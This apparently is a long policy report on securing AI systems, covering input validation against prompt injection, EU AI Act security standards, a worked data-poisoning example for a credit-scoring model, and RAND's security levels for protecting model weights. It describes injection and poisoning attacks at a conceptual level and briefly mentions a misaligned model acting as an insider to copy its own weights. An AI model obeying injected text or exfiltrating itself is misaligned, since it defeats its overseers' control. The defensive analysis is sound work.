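SP 800-53's control SI-10, information input validation, requires an organisation to check that the inputs it specifies are valid. The checks can cover length, permitted characters, numerical range and acceptable values. One purpose is to screen input before it reaches software that might wrongly execute it as a command.

Checking input is easy on a retailer's online returns form. An order number has eight digits, the purchase date falls within the last 30 days and the reason comes from a menu. If somebody types a database command into the order number box, the website rejects it because it isn't eight digits. The programmer only needs to know what a real order number looks like, not how to recognise the attack.

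The assistant has to accept email, and customers can write whatever they like. The retailer can limit an email's length and block odd characters, but "my refund has already been approved, please pay it" is a valid sentence that an honest customer or a thief might write. The retailer therefore can't separate honest requests from fraudulent ones by defining what a valid email looks like.

SI-10 has an enhancement that restricts input to trusted sources and approved formats. That would work for an assistant that reads only internal stock reports, but a customer service assistant has to read messages from strangers. A scanner for hidden instructions is worth having, but its result is a guess about whether a text is hostile, unlike a check that a number has eight digits.

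SI-10 assumes that the organisation can say in advance what safe input looks like, which is not true here. The control is still useful when the assistant tries to pay a refund, because the assistant's output becomes the input to the refund software, and that input has a fixed form.

| Check | Returns form | Email to the assistant | Assistant's call to the refund software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Eight-digit order number | Almost any text | Eight-digit order number |
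| Range | Purchase within 30 days | Length only | No more than the customer paid |
| Acceptable values | Reason from a menu | No possible list | Order marked "refund approved" in the database |

The checks in the last column stop the thief from getting any money even if an email completely fools the model. Prompt injection is still possible, but the retailer has put an old control where the control's assumption holds. This works less well for the assistant's written replies, which are free text again. Software can check that a reply goes to the right customer, but not that every sentence in it is fit to send.

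NIST's May paper on agents recommends both cleaning up outside text and treating all of it as untrusted, with firm checks before any tool call or sensitive action. But the January outline, under a control for detecting unauthorised commands, suggests screening a model's input for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called this comparison dangerous. He was writing about language models, while the outline is about predictive models, many of which take in only numbers. However, one of the outline's two use cases is screening job applicants' CVs, and an employer could easily use a language model for that. The sentence will be wrong if NIST copies it into the overlay for generative AI.

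### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 27090 add

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, as ISO 27001 does for information security, and a company can have its system certified. It also covers subjects that a security standard does not, such as how an AI system might affect the people it makes decisions about, where its data came from and who looks after the system from design to retirement. Because security is only one of its subjects, a certified company has a process for managing AI but may have no particular defence against prompt injection.

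ISO/IEC 27090 addresses AI security more directly. It gives guidance on threats to AI systems, including poisoning, evasion and model theft, and on ways to deal with them. It was still a draft in 2025. Because it is guidance, companies cannot be certified against it. A company would naturally use 27001 to run its security programme, 42001 to run its AI programme and 27090 to help choose AI-specific controls within both.

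### Attempts to measure the gaps

Two studies from 2026 put ratings or numbers on framework gaps, and both need careful reading.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. Each framework got one to three points per threat. The framework from the Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, scored highest at 65.3%. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to AI risks in general, scored lower. The worst-covered category was non-determinism, the tendency of the same input to produce different behaviour, with an average of 1.231 points out of three. Five of the threats were not covered by any framework.

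The percentages probably overstate how well the frameworks cover the threats, because on a scale from one to three, a framework that ignores every threat still gets a third of the available points. If the percentages are shares of the maximum, as the other figures suggest, the OWASP guidance would get about 48% on a scale that starts at zero. That would also explain how the paper can report that no framework covers most of any single category.

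The study is unfair to NIST in another way. An AI model wrote the first list of about 1,700 threats, and the researchers told it to explain how each one differed from risks that NIST's publications already address. They then marked NIST's framework down for not covering the threats that remained. One certified specialist did the first review of the list. The study is a useful catalogue of what might go wrong between agents, but it can't show what share of real attacks any framework would stop.

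*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) identified ten causes of AI-related security failure in government bodies. It rated coverage of each cause as full, partial or none in five frameworks, namely CSF 2.0, ISO 27001, ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and COBIT, a framework for managing a company's technology. None had specific enough provisions on "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. The paper cites a 2025 survey in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform.

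They explain that COBIT relies on an assumption that no longer holds. It assumes that decisions about technology go through formal channels, but an employee can start using a chatbot in a minute without asking anyone. Their verdict on ISO 27001 is more doubtful. They find no control for AI tools adopted by staff outside the IT department, but the standard's annex has a control for using cloud services, and an employee who pastes citizens' records into a chatbot is using a cloud service. The problem looks more like a failure to apply an existing control.

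The researchers based the ratings on their own reading of the texts and have not yet tested them with outside experts. The paper also credits NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with full coverage of explainability through an "Explain function" that doesn't exist, even though it correctly lists the framework's four functions as govern, map, measure and manage.

Both studies compare lists of problems with the text of documents. This method can find missing controls, but it will usually overlook broken assumptions. For example, SI-10 appears to cover injection attacks well, and the problem only becomes clear when someone tries to apply it to an email. The method also can't detect unused controls, because that would require visiting the organisation.

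### Adapt the old rules or write new ones?

The argument for adapting existing controls has four steps:

1. An AI system is software on ordinary computers, with accounts, storage and networks like any other.
2. Ordinary controls protect those parts whether or not one of them is a model.
3. Where a control doesn't suit the model itself, an overlay can change it or add another.
4. Organisations already have staff, tools and auditors who know the existing controls, so a second rulebook would add cost and confusion.

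NIST's April paper supports the claim about ordinary parts by noting that encrypting stored model weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data. It also reports that people consulted on the Profile consistently wanted it to build on existing frameworks.

The best objection to relying on overlays is that they can change a control's wording but can't supply a technique that nobody has. Rewording SI-10, the input validation control, won't make it possible to tell an honest customer's sentence from a thief's. Worse, an adapted control keeps its familiar name and number, so a security team may assume that it works as well as it always did.

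The argument for separate rules starts from that danger:

1. Existing security practice assumes that an organisation can define correct behaviour, locate a flaw and remove it.
2. A model's behaviour comes from data, and its flaws often have no location.
3. Controls built on the old assumption will therefore create false confidence.
4. AI needs controls that start from how models really behave.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argued that the public registers in which companies record software vulnerabilities suit fixed flaws in code, and that AI needs its own ways of describing flaws and scoring their severity. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* noted the same year that AI had no equivalent of SP 800-53 and called for a catalogue of controls for the most capable models. European standards bodies have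 since moved partly in this direction by writing separate AI security documents.

The best reply is that a new rulebook would lack the same techniques. If nobody can reliably detect hidden instructions, a new control called "prevent prompt injection" is no better than an old one called "validate input". Restricting what the assistant can reach, checking its requests with ordinary software and keeping logs are all old defences, and they limit the damage most reliably. The claim about models may be true without applying to the whole system, because most of the system isn't a model.

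On this evidence, adapting existing controls is the better default. Separate rules make sense where the catalogue has nothing, as with testing a model for backdoors. The objection about false confidence is a good one, so the text of each adapted control should state which assumption the control depends on and where AI breaks it. NIST's outline already has a field for assumptions under every control. In the samples, NIST uses it mainly to note which processes the organisation can be expected to have in place.

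## Requirements for AI systems in the new European standards

ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies, published general security requirements for AI systems in December 2025. The other two, CEN and CENELEC, are still working on a narrower document for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Both documents cover poisoning and prompt injection, but only the CEN and CENELEC document is meant to help companies show that they comply with the Act.

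### Baseline and harmonised standards

A baseline standard, such as ETSI's EN 304 223, is a published set of minimum security requirements. Following it doesn't change a company's legal position under the AI Act.

A harmonised standard does change that position, because it creates a presumption of conformity. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that a regulator then treats a product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. For the AI Act, the process works like this:

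1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that supports particular articles of the law.
2. A joint committee drafts it, with an annex that matches its requirements to those articles. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine this annex.
3. The Commission checks whether the draft is eligible, before any public consultation, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation.
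4. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it. This stage is called the enquiry, and a final vote normally follows.
5. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

A provider that relies on a cited standard still has to comply with the law, but the burden of proof changes, as Bisconti and Galisai point out. The provider can point to a method that the Commission has already accepted, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why. Without a standard, the provider has to defend its own method in detail. The Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman therefore slightly overstates the effect when it says that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant".

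By early December 2026, one AI Act standard, EN 18286, had completed the whole process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to run its work. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, as they announced in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, but it had no special legal effect until the Official Journal cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates that effect to 14 October.

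Following EN 18286 gives a provider a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard also touches on cybersecurity, but following it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15, which covers cybersecurity.

Committees outside government are writing standards with legal consequences, and outsiders find the work hard to follow. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

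### ETSI's baseline standard

*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the trade association techUK, traces EN 304 223 to the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice on AI cyber security and to earlier guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA. ETSI turned this material into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European Standard that December. The standard's definition of an end-user still mentions "the voluntary Code", apparently left over from the earlier text. The UK government planned to update its Code to match the standard.

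The standard has 13 principles in five phases, from design to disposal. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 have at least one "shall" and 23 have only recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions with "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
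| Development | 5. Identify and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

The standard's recommendations are concentrated in a few places. It requires system operators, such as the retailer, to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse those logs. It also requires developers to test a system before releasing it, but their own staff can run the tests because the standard only recommends using independent testers.

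The provisions on human responsibility are also mostly recommendations. Under Principle 4, developers should "make it easy for humans to assess outputs that they are responsible for". Only one of its five provisions uses "shall". It requires a company that counts human oversight as a safeguard against a risk to build, verify and maintain the technical measures that make the oversight work. This rule is useful because a retailer could not simply write "staff approve all refunds" in its risk register if staff see only an "approve" button and never the customer's email.

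The standard divides most of the work among three roles:

- Developers shall keep an audit trail of their models, datasets and prompts. They shall record where public training data came from, because poisoning may come to light only after training, if at all. They shall also publish cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a customer check that a model file is the one the developer released.
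- System operators shall test a system before using it, prepare recovery plans for attacks on AI, and explain the system's limits to users. If they choose a poorly documented model, they shall justify that choice in writing and add safeguards.
- Data custodians, who control access to data and its integrity, shall make sure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data it was trained on. Developers and operators shall involve them when deleting or transferring a model.

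The furniture retailer, which is also a data custodian, must meet several requirements. For example, ETSI requires operators as well as developers to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which few furniture retailers could do without hiring someone.

The standard has sensible requirements for weaknesses that can't be fully fixed, such as prompt injection. When developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell system operators, who must plan for it and warn their users. This at least gives the retailer the information it needs to restrict what the assistant can do.

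According to the ETSI standard, "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after an organisation applies controls. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee, was more optimistic. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) quotes him as promising "full confidence in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy, and secure by design". The standard's warning fits the evidence on prompt injection and poisoning better than his promise does.

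### The draft standard for high-risk systems

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attack. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is a draft meant to spell out those measures. Its central chapter has 25 headings, one for each combination of the five problems and the five kinds of measure. The draft uses "control" to mean a measure that limits an attack's consequences over time, while most security frameworks use the word for any safeguard.

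The draft covers only AI-specific security and leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider could follow all of it and still lose its model through a stolen password. It also covers generative AI only briefly. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its measures chapter has about one page on threats to generative models and about eleven on everything else. That could be a problem for a provider that uses a language model to screen job applications, which is a high-risk use.

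### Data poisoning in a credit-scoring model

Suppose the furniture retailer lets customers pay in instalments and buys a credit-scoring system from a specialist firm. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the firm has a provider's duties. The firm retrains its model every three months on repayment records from 40 shops.

Fraudsters bribe an employee at one shop to add 300 invented customers, all listed as working for the same fictitious company and repaying on time. The model learns to rate people who work there as excellent borrowers. The fraudsters then apply for credit under that employer's name, with no intention of repaying.

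Under the draft's method, the firm would first record what the model decides, who supplies its data, how often the firm retrains it, and which assets an attacker might want to alter. In this case, the repayment records matter as much as the model.

The next step is to identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks. The vulnerability is that the model learns from records the firm can't check, and can give a lot of weight to a rare employer. The threat is someone who can add records and profit from a wrong score. The draft defines risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its probability. If fraudsters could obtain 100 loans of €3,000 before anyone noticed, the loss would be €300,000. With a 5% chance of this happening in a given year, the expected annual loss is €15,000. The firm can use this figure to judge roughly what a safeguard is worth, although the 5% is a guess and the calculation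 leaves out honest applicants whom the altered model might score wrongly.

The firm then chooses measures of each kind:

| Kind of measure | What the firm might do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Check that employers exist, and limit how much any one shop's records can influence the model |
| Detect | Compare the old and new models after retraining, and flag small groups whose scores have jumped |
| Respond | Stop automatic approvals and go back to the previous model |
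| Resolve | Remove the false records, retrain and find out how they got in |
| Control | Send large loans to people with an unfamiliar employer to a human, so that an undetected attack costs less |

The draft has separate testing clauses on resistance to poisoning and on the events that trigger a new test. Our firm could add 300 false records to a copy of its data, retrain the model on that copy and see whether the comparison catches the change. It would be sensible to repeat this after every retraining, because testing only at launch would miss an attack in the next batch of records.

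The firm also needs criteria for passing the test. It might decide that 300 false records must not raise any group's approval rate by more than two percentage points. Setting the amount of false data as a percentage of the training data would be a poor basis for this test, because the earlier experiments on language models found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. A credit model may behave differently.

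Finally, the firm documents the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and test results, and writes instructions for the retailer. The instructions would have to explain, for example, that switching off human review of large loans removes a safeguard.

### From the enquiry to the legal deadlines

CEN and CENELEC submitted prEN 18282 to their members for enquiry on 7 May 2026. Public comment in Lithuania ran from 15 May to 14 July. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development in July. CEN and CENELEC list it at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. As a draft, it has no legal effect and, according to its cover, may not be called a European Standard.

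To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the final vote, and that they would address the enquiry comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, even a good objection from last summer may have no effect on the first published text.

A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it. EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to reach that point. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would reach it around April 2027.

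The late standards have already delayed the law. Credit-scoring firms were originally due to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed them. The reasons given in its recitals are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment systems.

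Under the new dates reported in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, education, border control and credit scoring. From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

These dates don't depend on the standards. If prEN 18282 is late again, the credit-scoring firm must still comply with Article 15 in December 2027 and justify its own method. A firm that waits for the final text before it starts collecting records of where its data came from could easily run out of time.

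The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A credit-scoring system sold in November 2027 could therefore avoid requirements that would apply to an identical type of system first sold in January 2028. If providers regularly retrain an existing system, its exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant design change.

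### How the Cyber Resilience Act fits in

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements, including software and connected devices. It requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, make the default settings secure and provide security updates. It applies in full from December 2027, according to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026).

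Some products fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, such a product can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. To qualify, the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

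The last condition means that general security measures are not enough. If a company sells credit-scoring software that banks install on their own computers, strong passwords and prompt updates may satisfy much of the Cyber Resilience Act, but they don't prevent data poisoning, such as the addition of 300 invented borrowers to the training data. The company's declaration would have to show protection against that as well. A firm that offers credit scoring only as an online service would generally fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act and couldn't use this route.

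The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are at different stages. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first to 18 November 2026. In the summer, ETSI opened a consultation on 17 candidate harmonised standards for products such as password managers, smart home assistants and connected toys.

If these standards and prEN 18282 all become harmonised, a manufacturer could use them together, with prEN 18282 covering the AI-specific part of its product's security and the other standards covering the rest. This would suit prEN 18282, which assumes that ordinary security measures, such as passwords and patches, are handled separately.

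### Should the standards set pass marks?

A provider might follow every step of these documents and still sell a weak system. For example, a competitor of the credit-scoring firm could test its model with 30 false records instead of 300, and accept a rise of ten percentage points in a group's approval rate instead of two. It would still have a risk assessment, a set of measures, a test and an acceptance criterion, so its documentation would look just as good as the firm's.

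The ETSI document and prEN 18282 both give organisations some discretion over which security measures to use. ETSI tells system operators to consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls. Under prEN 18282, a provider can use alternative measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided it justifies them in its documentation. The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. But its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long and covers hiring software, medical devices and lifts, so it has little room for numerical criteria suited to each.

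The problem is more serious for a harmonised standard because of the presumption of conformity. An authority that thinks the competitor's system is too weak would have to show why, without an agreed number to cite.

The usual objection to a fixed pass mark is that it would soon be out of date. European standards take about six years on average to write, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). Attacks on AI change within months. In the January 2025 hijacking test described earlier, new attacks worked far more often than the strongest existing one. A very vulnerable agent could therefore have met a pass mark based on known attacks, which could create more false confidence than having no pass mark.

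Bisconti and Galisai add that no single threshold could suit every use. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the test methods and that profiles for each sector set the thresholds. A banking profile, for example, could say how many false records a credit model must withstand and how much its approvals may change.

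China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024) shows that numerical requirements are possible. It required providers to test at least 1,000 sampled outputs and at least 90% of them to be acceptable. But this test mostly measures whether a model produces forbidden content, rather than whether an attacker can take control of it. By contrast, the 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems from Singapore's cybersecurity agency offer voluntary advice for each stage of a system's life and set no comparable pass mark.

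A general standard takes years to revise, so it makes sense to leave out numbers that would become outdated. This does not justify having no numbers anywhere, because even an outdated minimum would exclude the worst systems. The competitor's ten percentage points would compare poorly with almost any published figure.

The rules for testing are also likely to last longer than the scores. A standard could require attacks that the developer has not seen before, a minimum number of attempts and a report of how much the results vary. The number of attempts matters because a vulnerable system can pass a short test by luck. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar attacks succeed, the provider would need about 300 attempts with no successful attack. Bisconti and Galisai recommend confidence intervals for the same reason, along with test environments that let outsiders repeat the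 measurements.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard to four years. It also proposed letting companies use some intermediate results as evidence of compliance before a standard is finished. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal. Even four years is too long for sector thresholds that depend on the latest attacks, so these would need a separate document that regulators or standards bodies can revise at least once a year.

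## Security levels for protecting model weights

The theft of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, could affect national security, whereas a credit-scoring firm whose model was stolen would face embarrassment and financial loss.

### Why stolen weights differ from other stolen data

A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights. A company can change stolen passwords, and a stolen customer list slowly goes out of date, but someone who steals weights can run the model indefinitely and make more copies without ever contacting the developer's servers again.

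The thief also avoids most of the cost of developing the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training the most powerful models now costs billions of dollars, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Besides the weights, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together), and may be able to work out the architecture from the stolen file.

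Many of a commercial model's safeguards run on the developer's servers, which scan requests, block some of them, keep logs and suspend abusive customers. A stolen copy of the weights lacks these safeguards. It is still trained to refuse certain requests, but the thief can fine-tune it on examples of harmful requests with helpful answers until it stops refusing.

RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites the 2023 leak of Meta's language model and the 2024 leak of a model from the French company Mistral.

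### What a security level claims

A security level is a claim about which attackers a system can probably stop. A capability level describes what a model can do, and therefore how dangerous it would be if malicious people obtained it. A model can rank high on one and low on the other. For example, a frontier model stored on an unlocked laptop has a high capability level but a low security level.

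Security levels are easy to confuse with capability levels because developers' policies link them, usually in the form "if a model can do this, we will protect it against these attackers". Some policies give the combination a single name, such as "AI safety level". Applying such a rule requires testing the model's capabilities as well as the security of the building, the network and the staff.

A security level describes which attackers a system can stop, so a system's level can fall even if its defences stay the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. If criminals gain abilities that only intelligence agencies used to have, a system that could stop criminals in 2024 may no longer stop them.

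### RAND's five levels

The 2024 report defined five classes of attacker and a security level to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
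| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, restricted software for using the weights | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, processing that keeps weights encrypted in memory | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network | Eight |

To build this scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. They scored from one to five how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. For example, they gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning software, and the most capable state more than 80% (RAND, 2024). A measure against a particular attack belongs to the lowest security level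 whose attackers could plausibly carry it out.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. The definitions reflect this doubt, since a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attackers its level covers, while a system at SL5 can only "plausibly" be claimed to do so.

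The word "most" in the top two definitions also matters, because a single successful theft is enough to compromise the weights. If a developer's defences stop 90% of a state's operations, and the state attempts ten separate operations over several years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Limiting how fast data can leave a system is a disputed measure that shows the kind of choice the higher security levels involve. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit still allows roughly 20,000 words of text per second, or 50 words a second for each of about 400 people. That may be enough for a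 research team but is far too little for a popular chatbot. A public service needs many such connections, and a thief might copy some of the weights through each. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful, and others considered them both ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic adopted an early version in May 2025.

### The 2026 controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is closer to a working checklist than the 2024 measures, which RAND did not intend as a complete standard or as something to enforce. The 2026 report has 262 controls adapted from NIST's SP 800-53, and RAND expects that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

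The controls address 31 highly feasible attack routes open to organised criminals and insiders. The 2024 report judged eight of its 38 routes likely infeasible for anyone below the level of a leading state agency, which leaves a similar number, 30. SL3 is not designed to stop state operations, so a developer that completes all 262 controls can truthfully claim SL3 and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

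The 2024 benchmark for SL3 shows the main kinds of measure involved:

- **Storage.** The developer keeps all copies of the weights in a few controlled places, on machines used for nothing else. A forgotten copy on a test server would defeat every other measure.
- **Access.** Few people may use the weights, sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and authorised staff work through software that makes copying difficult. A researcher can send the model a question without being able to download the file.
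- **Monitoring.** People and software look for unusual activity, and the security team regularly checks whether an intruder is already inside.
- **Staff and suppliers.** An insider threat programme looks for employees who might steal or sell access. Suppliers have to meet a security standard comparable to the developer's own.
- **Testing.** A well-funded outside team attacks the system with access to its design and code, including by playing the part of a dishonest employee.

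RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs because defending against each costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. Restricting insiders also helps against outsiders, since a hacker who has taken over an engineer's laptop is hard to distinguish from the engineer.

A misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, might act as an insider and try to copy its own weights to an outside server. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a distinct insider threat, though its first draft has no measures specific to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the ways to block harmful actions by the company's own models.

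### What the law requires

The laws that mention model weights mostly require developers to have a security plan, but let them decide how good it should be.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Duty concerning weights |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework that describes how the developer secures unreleased weights, and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 | Broadly the same approach, after amendments that brought it close to California's |
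| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Signed on 6 July 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 | Adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Applies since August 2025 | Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Name the attackers that the security measures should stop, then adopt measures to match |

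California requires developers to publish a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, which gives it an incentive to promise less. A company breaks the law if it promises SL4 and falls short, but not if it promises only sensible precautions and takes them.

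According to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the Illinois law goes further by requiring the safeguards themselves. It specifies what the safeguards should prevent but not how strong an attacker they must withstand. A court could reach very different answers depending on whether it had a burglar or an intelligence agency in mind.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. Its requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity is vague, and the code of practice offers one way to show compliance. Signatories to the code must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outsiders. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, but the code does not require SL3 by name. Signatories give their full framework to the EU's AI Office and can choose to publish only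 a summary.

Large developers in California already have to publish a plan, and the other American laws add duties in January. None of the duties described here requires a developer to reach a particular RAND security level.

### What developers promise and where they stand

The developers' own policies are more specific than the laws, though they change often. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale to recommend security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires security controls for models with "High" capability but doesn't express them as a RAND level. Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard, in use since May 2025, is designed to stop criminals and most insiders, but not sophisticated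 insiders or governments that make a determined effort against the company.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the information came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, also told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

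The report is credible because it fits what Anthropic has admitted. According to Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic told the newspaper that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security and needed government help. OpenAI said it used many layers of protection, including AI tools.

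These replies concern attackers above SL3, and the possible shortfall at SL3 itself is harder to excuse. In 2024 RAND listed several priorities, including keeping weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access and running insider threat programmes. None was widely in use, and RAND thought all of them feasible within a year. More than two years later, two of the richest AI developers have apparently not clearly reached SL3, the level that includes most of those measures.

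### Should the law require SL4 or SL5?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Compulsory security is normal in some other industries, and RAND has studied how nuclear, chemical and health care regulators enforce it. The case for making SL4 or SL5 compulsory for frontier developers depends on whether states will try to steal weights, how much damage a theft would do, whether developers can reach the required level in time and whether their research can bear the burden.

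States will very probably try to steal model weights. RAND cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and points to the Operation Aurora hackers, who took trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies. Officials interviewed for RAND's report said that most state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a lack of confirmed thefts by states is weak evidence that none has happened.

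But a state may not need the weights, because it could use distillation, which trains a new model on a better model's answers. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to do this. A rival might also learn how the developer trained its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some discoveries about training can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer could therefore spend heavily on moving its weights to SL5 and still lose much of its lead through such leaks.

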